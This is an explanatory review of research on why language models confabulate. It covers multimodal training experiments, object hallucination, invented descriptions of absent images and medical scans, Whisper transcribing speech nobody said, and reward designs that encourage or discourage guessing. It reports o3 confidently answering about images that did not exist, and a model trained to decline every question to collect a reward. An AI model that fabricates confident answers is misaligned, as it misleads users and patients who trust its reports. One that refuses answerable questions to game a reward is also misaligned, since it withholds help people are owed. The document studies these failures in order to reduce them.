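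These studies measure how closely models resemble people. A model can differ from people without producing false statements, for example by linking "justice" with "law" before "anger".

### Where confabulations occur

The best-known confabulations are about names, dates and titles, and include invented birthdays, dissertations and legal citations. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers whose court filing relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer would check whether a case exists by searching a database rather than by observing the world directly. People learn nearly all such facts from text or speech.

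By contrast, text-only models from 2022 already got about four in five typical colours right. So errors don't seem to be concentrated in sensory matters, as they should be if missing perception were the main cause. But the comparison is rough, because a blind guess among 11 colours is right far more often than one among 365 dates, and Paik and colleagues deliberately chose common objects, while tests of factual recall often ask about obscure people. Wrong dates are also easy to catch, whereas few readers would notice if a model wrongly described how a loom's pedals feel underfoot.

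Comparing facts of the same kind gives better evidence. A text-only model has seen neither Neil Armstrong nor an obscure chemist, so it has equally little grounding for both, but it is much more likely to get the chemist's details wrong. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the subjects of biographies became less familiar. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess also raised its error rate sharply without altering its connection to the world. Missing grounding might be a background condition for all these errors, but it can't explain why the error rate changes, because it stays the same in each comparison.

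Floridi and colleagues could reply that their argument isn't specific to sensory subjects, since they hold that a model can't distinguish plausible sentences from true ones on any subject. That avoids the prediction about colours and smells, but it is too strong. Kadavath and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that separate facts a model has learned from facts it hasn't, although imperfectly. A well-read person trying to recall a stranger's birthday has no better signal to rely on, yet will usually admit to not knowing it. Perhaps that honesty comes from a lifetime of finding out when one is wrong, but that would make feedback the cause, with eyesight playing little part.

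Lack of perception probably causes some confabulation. PaLM's ratings of bodily movement had almost no relation to people's, but it still gave numbers, as the prompt required. A model asked how a loom feels underfoot might also produce a fluent description without any knowledge of the sensation. To find out how much this matters, researchers could compare how often models invent facts that appear equally often in text, such as the colour of an obscure beetle and the birthday of the entomologist who named it, after allowing for the different odds of a lucky guess. If the lack of perception matters, models should invent the beetle's colour more often than the birthday.

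## Whether training on images, sound or action reduces confabulation

If models confabulate because they have learned only from text, then models that also train on pictures should invent fewer answers, even to text-only questions. Several teams have trained closely matched models with and without pictures in the training data and found little difference in how well they handle ordinary text. But none of these comparisons measured how often a model invents an answer when it could have said "I don't know". There is much more evidence on how models handle pictures and sound, and it shows that they confabulate about those too.

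### Early comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. The two versions scored the same on 25 of them. The version with vision did better on seven, including a graduate admissions test in mathematics (163 against 157 out of 170), and worse on two. OpenAI included images in the questions that required them, so some of the small advantage may come from seeing diagrams during the exam. The company kept its training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell what else differed between the versions. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) that GPT-4 with vision did worse than the ordinary GPT-4 on language understanding and on common-sense knowledge of how things look.

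Exam scores are a poor measure of confabulation. *Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a closer one, truthfulness. The researchers connected small language models to an image encoder, trained them on 80,000 instructions about pictures, then removed the encoder and tested them on text alone. On one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, Llama 2's score rose from 38.9% to 46.0% with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Training all of the model's parameters raised the score only to 40.2%. The score of Vicuna, which had already been trained on chat transcripts, fell from 47.0% to 35.8%.

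The pictures contributed little to the gains. Tu and colleagues got most of the improvement when they trained models on the same instructions without the pictures. Adding the pictures raised scores by about 2.5 points on average. The Llama 2 model that gained most had barely learned to use pictures. When asked whether a picture contained a given object, it was right about half the time, no better than chance. TruthfulQA is also a poor test of confabulation, because repeating a popular myth is a different failure from inventing a birthday.

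### Matched models with and without pictures

Newer experiments train both text-only and multimodal models from scratch. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same 250 billion tokens of text and added between 0 and 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. The table shows how their largest model did on two sets of text-only factual questions.

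| Picture data added | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.7% | 56.1% |
| 25 billion tokens | 23.5% | 57.9% |
| 50 billion tokens | 21.4% | 57.5% |
| 75 billion tokens | 23.6% | 57.9% |

The models trained with pictures did slightly better on TriviaQA and no better overall on NaturalQuestions. These differences are small compared with the normal fluctuations during training. In the second half of its training, the model with the most picture data scored between 19.6% and 24.1% on NaturalQuestions. The models with pictures were also trained on more text, because the captions were added to the 250 billion tokens, and some captions may have contained answers.

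In a later experiment, *More Than Seeing*, the same team (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by training pairs of models on identical text, including the captions, in the same order. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received blank padding of the same length. On ordinary text, their prediction losses never differed by more than 0.13%, and their average scores on 15 language tests were close. The largest model trained with pictures did better than its counterpart on spatial problems described in words, such as finding a way through a maze, with 44.3% right against 39.9%. So a model can learn something from pictures that it uses in text, but these gains were in spatial reasoning and not in recalling facts.

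In one task, the models had to plan how to stack blocks into a tower. The model with pictures solved 27.6% of the problems and its partner 21.0%. It produced fewer than half as many plans that followed the rules without reaching the goal (523 against 1,121), but about twice as many with an impossible step, such as picking up a block that had another on top (882 against 427). These are reasoning mistakes, not confabulations, but one might have expected pictures to prevent impossible steps.

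The padding model is also close to a test of the hidden-context view, though Wu and colleagues don't present it as one. It had to learn to write captions for pictures it never received, much as a model trained on office messages learns to state meeting times without a diary. The comparison model received the pictures. If learning to describe unseen things makes a model invent things in general, the padding model should also invent more when asked about birthdays. The team's tests can't show whether it does, because they give credit on factual questions only for matching the reference answer, so "I don't know" and a made-up name both score zero.

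The closest comparison for video and action is in *Beyond Language Modeling*, by Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026). They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about as much multimodal data. The model trained on text and video predicted a collection of web text slightly better than the text-only model did, while a model trained on text, video, captioned pictures and records of actions predicted it slightly worse. This test does not measure whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact.

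This experiment also doesn't show what a model would learn by acting. A model trained on records of actions still predicts data it didn't produce, and it receives no information about the results of its own output. Ortega and colleagues' analysis suggests that such a model could fall into self-delusion just as a text-only model does.

Training on text also seems to help models with pictures more than training on pictures helps them with text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), adding language data to a fixed amount of visual data improved every kind of visual understanding tested, with especially large gains on questions that require knowledge. Training a model to generate pictures had roughly no effect on its other abilities.

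### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe pictures often mention things the pictures don't contain, an error called object hallucination. One early test, CHAIR, checks the objects named in a model's caption against those in the picture. Another, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?", and the correct answer is "no" half the time. Later tests are broader. According to *VTK-Bench* (2026), AMBER includes several types of hallucination, and HallusionBench has difficult questions that combine perception with logic.

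In POPE's three versions, testers choose the missing objects at random, from those common in the whole collection, or from those that usually appear alongside the objects in the picture. If a model relied only on the picture, the choice should make little difference. All six models that Tu and colleagues tested did best with random objects and worst with objects that usually appear together. For the one based on Vicuna, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 66.5%. A picture of a fork and a plate, for example, apparently made these models more likely to report a knife that wasn't there.

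We can see how a habit learned from text overrides a picture by writing the model's task as an update of odds. Let $k$ mean that there is a knife, $t$ the text so far and $v$ what the model extracts from the picture. Then

$$\frac{P(k \mid v,t)}{P(\text{not } k \mid v,t)} = \frac{P(k \mid t)}{P(\text{not } k \mid t)} \times \frac{P(v \mid k,t)}{P(v \mid \text{not } k,t)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the expectation from language alone, and the second is the evidence from the picture. Suppose that in the training text, a table with a fork and a plate also has a knife nine times out of ten, so the first ratio is 9. If the model extracts only weak evidence from the picture, three times as likely without a knife as with one, the second ratio is 1/3. The product is 9 × 1/3 = 3, so the model gives a 75% chance to a knife that isn't there. A model that predicts well will behave roughly as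 if it made this calculation, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

A person with a blurred photograph might reasonably make the same guess. The model confabulates when it writes "There is a knife beside the plate" without mentioning any doubt, as people do when they describe pictures they can see clearly. A model that saw the picture more clearly would make fewer wrong guesses. If the evidence in the picture favoured "no knife" by 90 to 1, the model would give the knife only a 9% chance.

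Larger models still have the problem. *VTK-Bench* separates undue reliance on text from language priors, which are expectations a model has before it is given the picture. Reliance on text fell substantially as models grew, but language priors remained the most common cause of failure. The benchmark has only 300 examples, so the exact share of failures due to each cause is uncertain.

Training a model to write out its reasoning can make its perception worse. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight models trained to reason about pictures with the models they came from. On five tests of perception, the reasoning models hallucinated more. A long chain of text may give a model more chances to follow language habits instead of the picture, but the comparison alone doesn't establish the cause.

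However, more training on text does not always do harm. In *VOLD* (2025), further training on text alone raised a vision model's score on HallusionBench from 46.3 to 49.8. The model's reasoning improved, but its score on a separate measure of perception fell from 58.4 to 54.4. HallusionBench requires both perception and reasoning, so the model may have given fewer wrong answers there because it reasoned better about what it perceived.

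### Pictures that are not there

An even simpler test is to ask about a picture without supplying one. OpenAI did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 gave responses classed as deceptive 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, describes these responses as confident answers about pictures that didn't exist. OpenAI calls them deceptive, but the test doesn't establish that o3 was trying to mislead anyone, and under the definition used here they are confabulations.

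Both models can process images, so having been trained on images can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI removed images from some of gpt-5-thinking's training tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The models surely differ in other ways, but this training explains the difference more directly than any change in perception would.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took questions about pictures in 20 categories, including medicine and science, and put them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without the pictures. On average, the models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. When given the extra instructions that developers commonly use in testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates.

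GPT-5 was among the models tested, so the 60% seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 9%. The 60% is an average across models, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 may also have learned to notice missing charts without learning to notice a missing photograph of someone's skin.

Models that invent images could harm patients, for example by diagnosing melanoma when a photograph has failed to upload. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of medical image, repeating each request 200 times without supplying the image. The model sometimes said that it found nothing wrong or couldn't make a diagnosis, but overall it more often named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Reporting bias may be part of the reason, since people have more cause to write about an abnormal scan than a normal one.

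The hidden-context argument explains this behaviour quite well. People who write answers to questions about pictures can normally see the pictures, so they seldom need to reply that one is missing. A model that imitates them learns to describe a picture whenever a question mentions one. OpenAI removed images during training, which supplied the examples of missing pictures that ordinary data lack.

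Models may also learn to ignore pictures because they can often answer correctly without them. On six widely used tests of visual understanding, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the pictures were missing. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored leading models that had the images, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have used clues in the wording of the questions and patterns in the answers. If training questions contain such clues, a model can score well without learning to use the picture, so adding pictures to the data does not guarantee that they will influence its answers.

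GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked the ordinary question and let it assume there was one. This complicates the idea that its answers to the ordinary question are just guesses. The researchers suggest the explicit instruction makes the model more conservative. Whatever the reason, a model's accuracy when told to guess is not a reliable measure of how much it can answer without a picture.

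A model could also ignore a picture it is given, and its answer would look the same as one based on the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the answers are very similar, the image probably had little influence.

### Speech that nobody spoke

Models trained on sound also confabulate. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, so unlike a text-only model it always had audio to base its words on. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used in research on language disorders. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or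 falsely implied that a statement came from an authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses.

Those pauses suggest a cause. During a silence, the audio contains no evidence for one word over another, so Whisper's output depends on what transcripts usually contain. In the equation for the knife, the second ratio is close to 1, so the first determines the outcome.

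Recordings without speech show this more clearly, because the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues found that the large version of Whisper wrote something for 40.3% of such recordings, often a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase typical of subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used different recordings and reported much higher rates, so the rate clearly depends on the sounds chosen. The large version did no better than a small one in that study, at 86.9% compared with 72.6%.

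Aparin and colleagues also found that Whisper's internal activations separated the recordings that led to invented speech from the others. Adjusting those activations cut the large version's rate of invented speech from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. This resembles evidence that language models often answer despite internal signs that they don't know the answer. Newer systems also invent speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech models wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings, while a model trained to register uncertainty in the signal did so for 4.5%. That model received the same kind of input as the others but had been trained to recognize when to write nothing.

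Text could still be to blame for some of these results. Whisper's stock phrases and the imaginary knife both come from habits of language, and perception may be too weak to correct them. That is different from claiming that models confabulate because they lack perception. If so, developers must also teach a model to rely on the picture or recording when it conflicts with the model's expectations, and to say so when there is no picture or recording.

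A text-only model can't describe a photograph, so POPE can't be used to compare it with a vision model. These test results show that perception doesn't prevent a model from confabulating about what it perceives, but they don't show whether perception makes a model slightly less likely to invent other facts, such as a person's birthday.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Comparing finished products is a poor way to test whether training on images, sound or action reduces confabulation, because too much else differs between them. A newer model with vision usually has more parameters, more text and different post-training than the text-only model it replaced. Comparisons between small research models can mislead for the same reason. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a text-only model scored higher than models trained on text and pictures. The researchers then trained another model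 on the same language data as one of the multimodal models, but without the pictures. The original text-only model still beat it by 5.7 points. Neither model had trained on pictures, so the gap came from differences in the text, in how the researchers grouped it into batches, and in the number of training steps.

A clean experiment would need at least three models of the same size, trained from scratch:

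| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Pictures | ordinary text, plus captions with their pictures |
| Blanks | the same text and captions, with padding in place of the pictures |
| Extra text | the same text and captions, with more text in place of the pictures |

Comparing the model trained on pictures with the one trained on blanks would isolate the effect of what the pictures show. The third model is necessary because "equal data" can also mean an equal total, in which case each picture replaces some text and the model gets worse at predicting text. Wu and colleagues estimate that models trained with pictures need about 5% to 17% more computing power to predict text as well as a text-only model, depending on the share of pictures.

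All three models would then go through the same post-training procedure. Because each model would have different gaps in its knowledge, the researchers should test what each one knows before choosing its "I don't know" replies, rather than use an identical set for all three. They should also keep a copy of each model without this training, to see the effect of the pictures alone.

The test questions would be in words only, with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain. Researchers would need to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Suppose the model trained with pictures gets 60% right and 32% wrong and abstains on 8%, while the model trained with blanks gets 50% right and 40% wrong and abstains on 10%. The pictures would have reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points, but both models would have answered 80% of the questions they didn't get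 right, instead of abstaining. The pictures would therefore have added knowledge without making the model less likely to guess.

The questions should include pairs of facts that are equally common in text but not in pictures, such as the obscure beetle's colour and the entomologist's birthday. If pictures merely add facts to the training data, they should help with the beetle's colour but not the birthday. If perception gives a model a better general sense of what it doesn't know, the model should guess less on both. The effect could be small, and detecting a drop in wrong answers from about 26% to 24% would take roughly 7,000 questions for each model (fewer if the analysis pairs each question across models), as well as several training runs to rule out chance.

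Testing whether action reduces confabulation would require a different control. One model could choose its own moves in a simulated world, while a second trained on recordings of those moves and their results. Both would receive the same information about the world, so any difference in how often they later invented answers would come from having acted.

The picture experiment would take less new work, because Wu and colleagues have already trained pairs of models, one with pictures and one with blanks, at sizes up to 3 billion active parameters. The remaining steps are to give both models in each pair the same post-training and ask them factual questions that they are free to decline.

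## Whether feedback after pretraining reduces confabulation

Some feedback after pretraining has greatly reduced confabulation, and some has made models guess more. If confabulation came simply from a lack of feedback, all of it should have helped. Before a chatbot is released, people have usually compared its replies, and programs have checked its answers to math and coding problems. In use, the chatbot may get more information from search results or from running code it has written.

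### What preference training does to confidence

In 2023, OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

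Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4's confidence was off by an average of 0.7 percentage points before post-training (an error of 0.007) and 7.4 points afterwards (0.074).

Those figures describe the model's internal probabilities, which ChatGPT's users never saw. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of the confidence that models state in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that after preference training, stated confidence was better calibrated than the internal probabilities, but Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that it was still too high.

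The effect of human feedback on false answers seems to depend on the task. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two small assistant models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, on four collections of factual questions, with and without additional reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Llama worked from memory, this training raised its share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8%. When the prompt included retrieved documents, the share fell from 54.1% to 49.6%. Qwen's figures moved in the same directions by about one percentage point each. Perhaps preferences reward accuracy more reliably when the prompt includes documents, because a judge can compare a reply with a document but not with a model's memory. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the effect of preference training on hallucination as still debated.

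Users also give feedback when they report errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual mistake. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. But the test favours new models because it consists of conversations in which older ones failed. A new model that made just as many errors overall, but on different questions, would still look better.

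### A stronger model that made more false claims

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions on publicly known facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for three models, all trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. The last column of the table is the share of questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers. This assumes that the reported error rates are shares of all questions, which fits o3's results on SimpleQA, where its accuracy and error rates add up to 100%.

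| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worst, since a smaller model knows less about the world. Less knowledge can't explain o3's errors, because o3 got more questions right than the older o1 while also giving about twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, but said that finding the cause would take more research.

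The figures support the first part of that explanation. o3 answered about 29 more questions per 100 than o1 did, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. When it didn't give the right answer, o3 gave a false one about 80% of the time, compared with 30% for o1. o3 had at least as much knowledge as o1, but was much less likely to leave a question unanswered.

Damani and colleagues blame a reward based only on whether an answer is right, which encourages guessing just as binary test scores do. They cite AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, on which reasoning training often made models worse at declining questions they can't answer. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models can become more overconfident as they reason for longer, although Mei's team and another also found cases where reflection improved calibration. The reward is a plausible cause of o3's guessing,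 but o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so something else must explain why the two differ so much.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tested a different reward, in which a wrong answer costs more if the model was more confident in it. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

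$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
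| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The honest figure earns the most. If the reward considered only correctness, every row would earn 0.30 on average, and the model would have no reason to prefer one figure to another. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so an honest report of confidence always scores best. An honest model scores $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

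This second property is easy to lose. If developers rewarded calibration alone, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would score a perfect 0. The absurd answer also scores higher if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, with 0 against an average of about −0.31 for the honest answer.

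Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that a careful reader would often be unsure. In a separate run, they trained the model on mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers, then the expected calibration error.

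| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other collections | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other collections | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

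Training the model to report honest confidence lowered its accuracy by less than one point on the kinds of question used in training. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the correctness reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same results. The comparison with the correctness reward is a little unfair, because that reward never required the model to state a confidence. But many of the wrong answers could be detected. A second copy of the base model, trained to judge the first model's answers, had a calibration error of only 0.07.

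After RLCR, the model's wrong answers usually come with a low confidence score, but the model gives them no less often. On HotpotQA, it was still wrong about 38% of the time. A birthday followed by "confidence: 1%" is not a confabulation, because it clearly signals doubt, but a chatbot that hid the number from its users would be confabulating as much as before.

### A separate score for "I don't know"

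Wei and colleagues let their models decline to answer. Their reward, TruthRL, is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a binary reward that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

The training program samples several replies to each question and makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose it samples four replies, two with wrong names and two that are "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all four score −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If one of the four is right, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less likely. Training with this reward can therefore make admissions of ignorance less likely, but never more likely.

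Under the TruthRL reward, the first group averages −0.5. "I don't know" scores higher than that, so the model becomes more likely to say it. More generally, "I don't know" scores above average whenever the group has more wrong replies than right ones. The model therefore learns to decline the questions it usually gets wrong, even though nobody labelled them in advance.

The table gives averages over the four question sets, with the models answering from memory. It also includes R-Tuning, in which researchers find questions the model can't answer and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them.

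| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
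| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

This experiment comes close to a direct test of the rewarded-guessing view. The binary and TruthRL versions of each model were trained with different scores for "I don't know", and that difference alone reduced Llama's wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%. The experiment shows that a reward can create or remove a habit of guessing, but not how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots came from such rewards.

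It also counts against the simplest form of the missing-feedback view. Both versions received a verdict on every answer they gave in training, yet one of them ended up giving more wrong answers than before. What the verdict distinguished mattered more than whether there was one. (Feedback can still cure self-delusion, which is a separate problem.)

The TruthRL results also give some support to the misjudged-knowledge view. If a model declined questions at random, its right and wrong answers would fall by the same proportion. Llama's wrong answers fell by 61% and its right answers by 3%, so it must have had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong. In Qwen, the falls were 79% and 18%. The loss of right answers looks larger when TruthRL is compared with the binary reward, which produced 5.7 more right answers per hundred questions in Llama and 10 more in Qwen.

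### How much to pay for an admission of ignorance

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the score for "I don't know" while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If "I don't know" earns $r$ points, a model with confidence $p$ in its answer should give it only when $2p - 1 > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, in that order.

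| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches the theory. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so under that row's scoring a model never has a reason to decline, and neither model did. The last row shows how training can go wrong. Granite learned to decline every question for a guaranteed 0.3 points each, when it could have kept answering the ones it was fairly sure of.

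Qwen's result in the last row is better, but less impressive than the drop in errors suggests. Before this training, when it had the option to answer "I don't know", it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. The percentage right minus the percentage wrong was 38.1 before training and 37.7 after. The trained model is better only if a false answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is a reasonable view in medicine. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

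On mathematics problems without answer options, the reward failed for a different reason. Granite initially wrote "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. After training with a reward of −0.25 for declining, it solved more problems but never declined. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", before training it with a reward of −0.5 for declining. This version got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%, compared with 46% right and 54% wrong at the start.

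Imitation can teach a model to say it doesn't know, and a reward based on the model's own results can then help it learn when to say so. Kang and colleagues found with trivia questions that training on randomly placed admissions of ignorance teaches a model the phrase but not when to use it. R-Tuning relies on imitation to teach both, and Llama lost far more right answers with it than with TruthRL.

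### Caution taught by example

Other researchers have tried to improve the examples instead of the reward. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, researchers checked a model's ability piece by piece, then fine-tuned it on answers that left out the parts it would get wrong or replaced them with "Unsure from Here". They used biographies, mathematics, programming and medicine. With the strictest setting, the share of correct pieces in answers from Llama 3 70B rose from 51% to 87%. The answers also became less complete, because the method has the model say less.

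These examples depend on testing what a particular model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, looked for training examples that would suit any model. They invented technical terms, confirmed with three search engines and a large text collection that the terms did not exist, and wrote questions that combined each one with a real term. The sample answers explained the real term and described the invented one as unknown. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in 400 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same number of examples, but in one of them, examples with these answers replaced about 13% of the ordinary instructions.

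On invented terms from subjects that were not in the training set, the median score rose by about 25 points for the Gemma models and by about one point or less for the Llama models. All the models improved by less than one point on factual accuracy in ordinary biographies. General knowledge scores fell by about 0.3 points and safety scores by between 0.5 and 2.3 points, though some of these falls were small enough to be due to chance. The models also claimed ignorance slightly more often on questions about real terms.

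The small gain on biographies makes sense if models mostly judge what they know by how familiar a name looks. Training them to decline questions about unfamiliar terms would then help little with questions about familiar people.

### Whether the gains carry over to other subjects

Developers can't train a model on every question its users will ask, so any remedy has to work on subjects the feedback didn't cover. The RLCR results are the best evidence that some of the benefit carries over. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics, fell from 0.40 to 0.21. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.46.

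An error of 0.21 is still large. It means that the model's stated confidence on those questions differed from its success rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 3 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. It had learned to express some doubt in general, but its stated confidence was much less accurate on new material.

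The researchers tried to improve the mathematics model by first fine-tuning it on 500 sample discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Its calibration error on subjects other than mathematics fell further, from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget things.

### Documents and search results

A search engine supplies facts the model lacks, so it should help with rare facts regardless of why the model guesses. Wei and colleagues tested the same questions with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

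| Model | Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | no | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | no | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none added | no | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none added | yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
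| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | no | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | yes | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Documents helped the ordinary Qwen model a great deal. They also helped Llama give more right answers, but didn't reduce its wrong ones. Llama declined fewer questions when it had documents to read, and some of the extra answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require combining several facts, its wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Retrieved pages can be irrelevant or mistaken, and a page that mentions the right person but not the date in question may make a guess look better supported than it is.

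With the same documents, the TruthRL versions mainly went from admitting ignorance to answering correctly. Qwen's right answers doubled, while its wrong answers rose by less than two points. So supplying the missing fact and discouraging guesses are separate remedies, and in these small models the reward reduced wrong answers more than the documents did.

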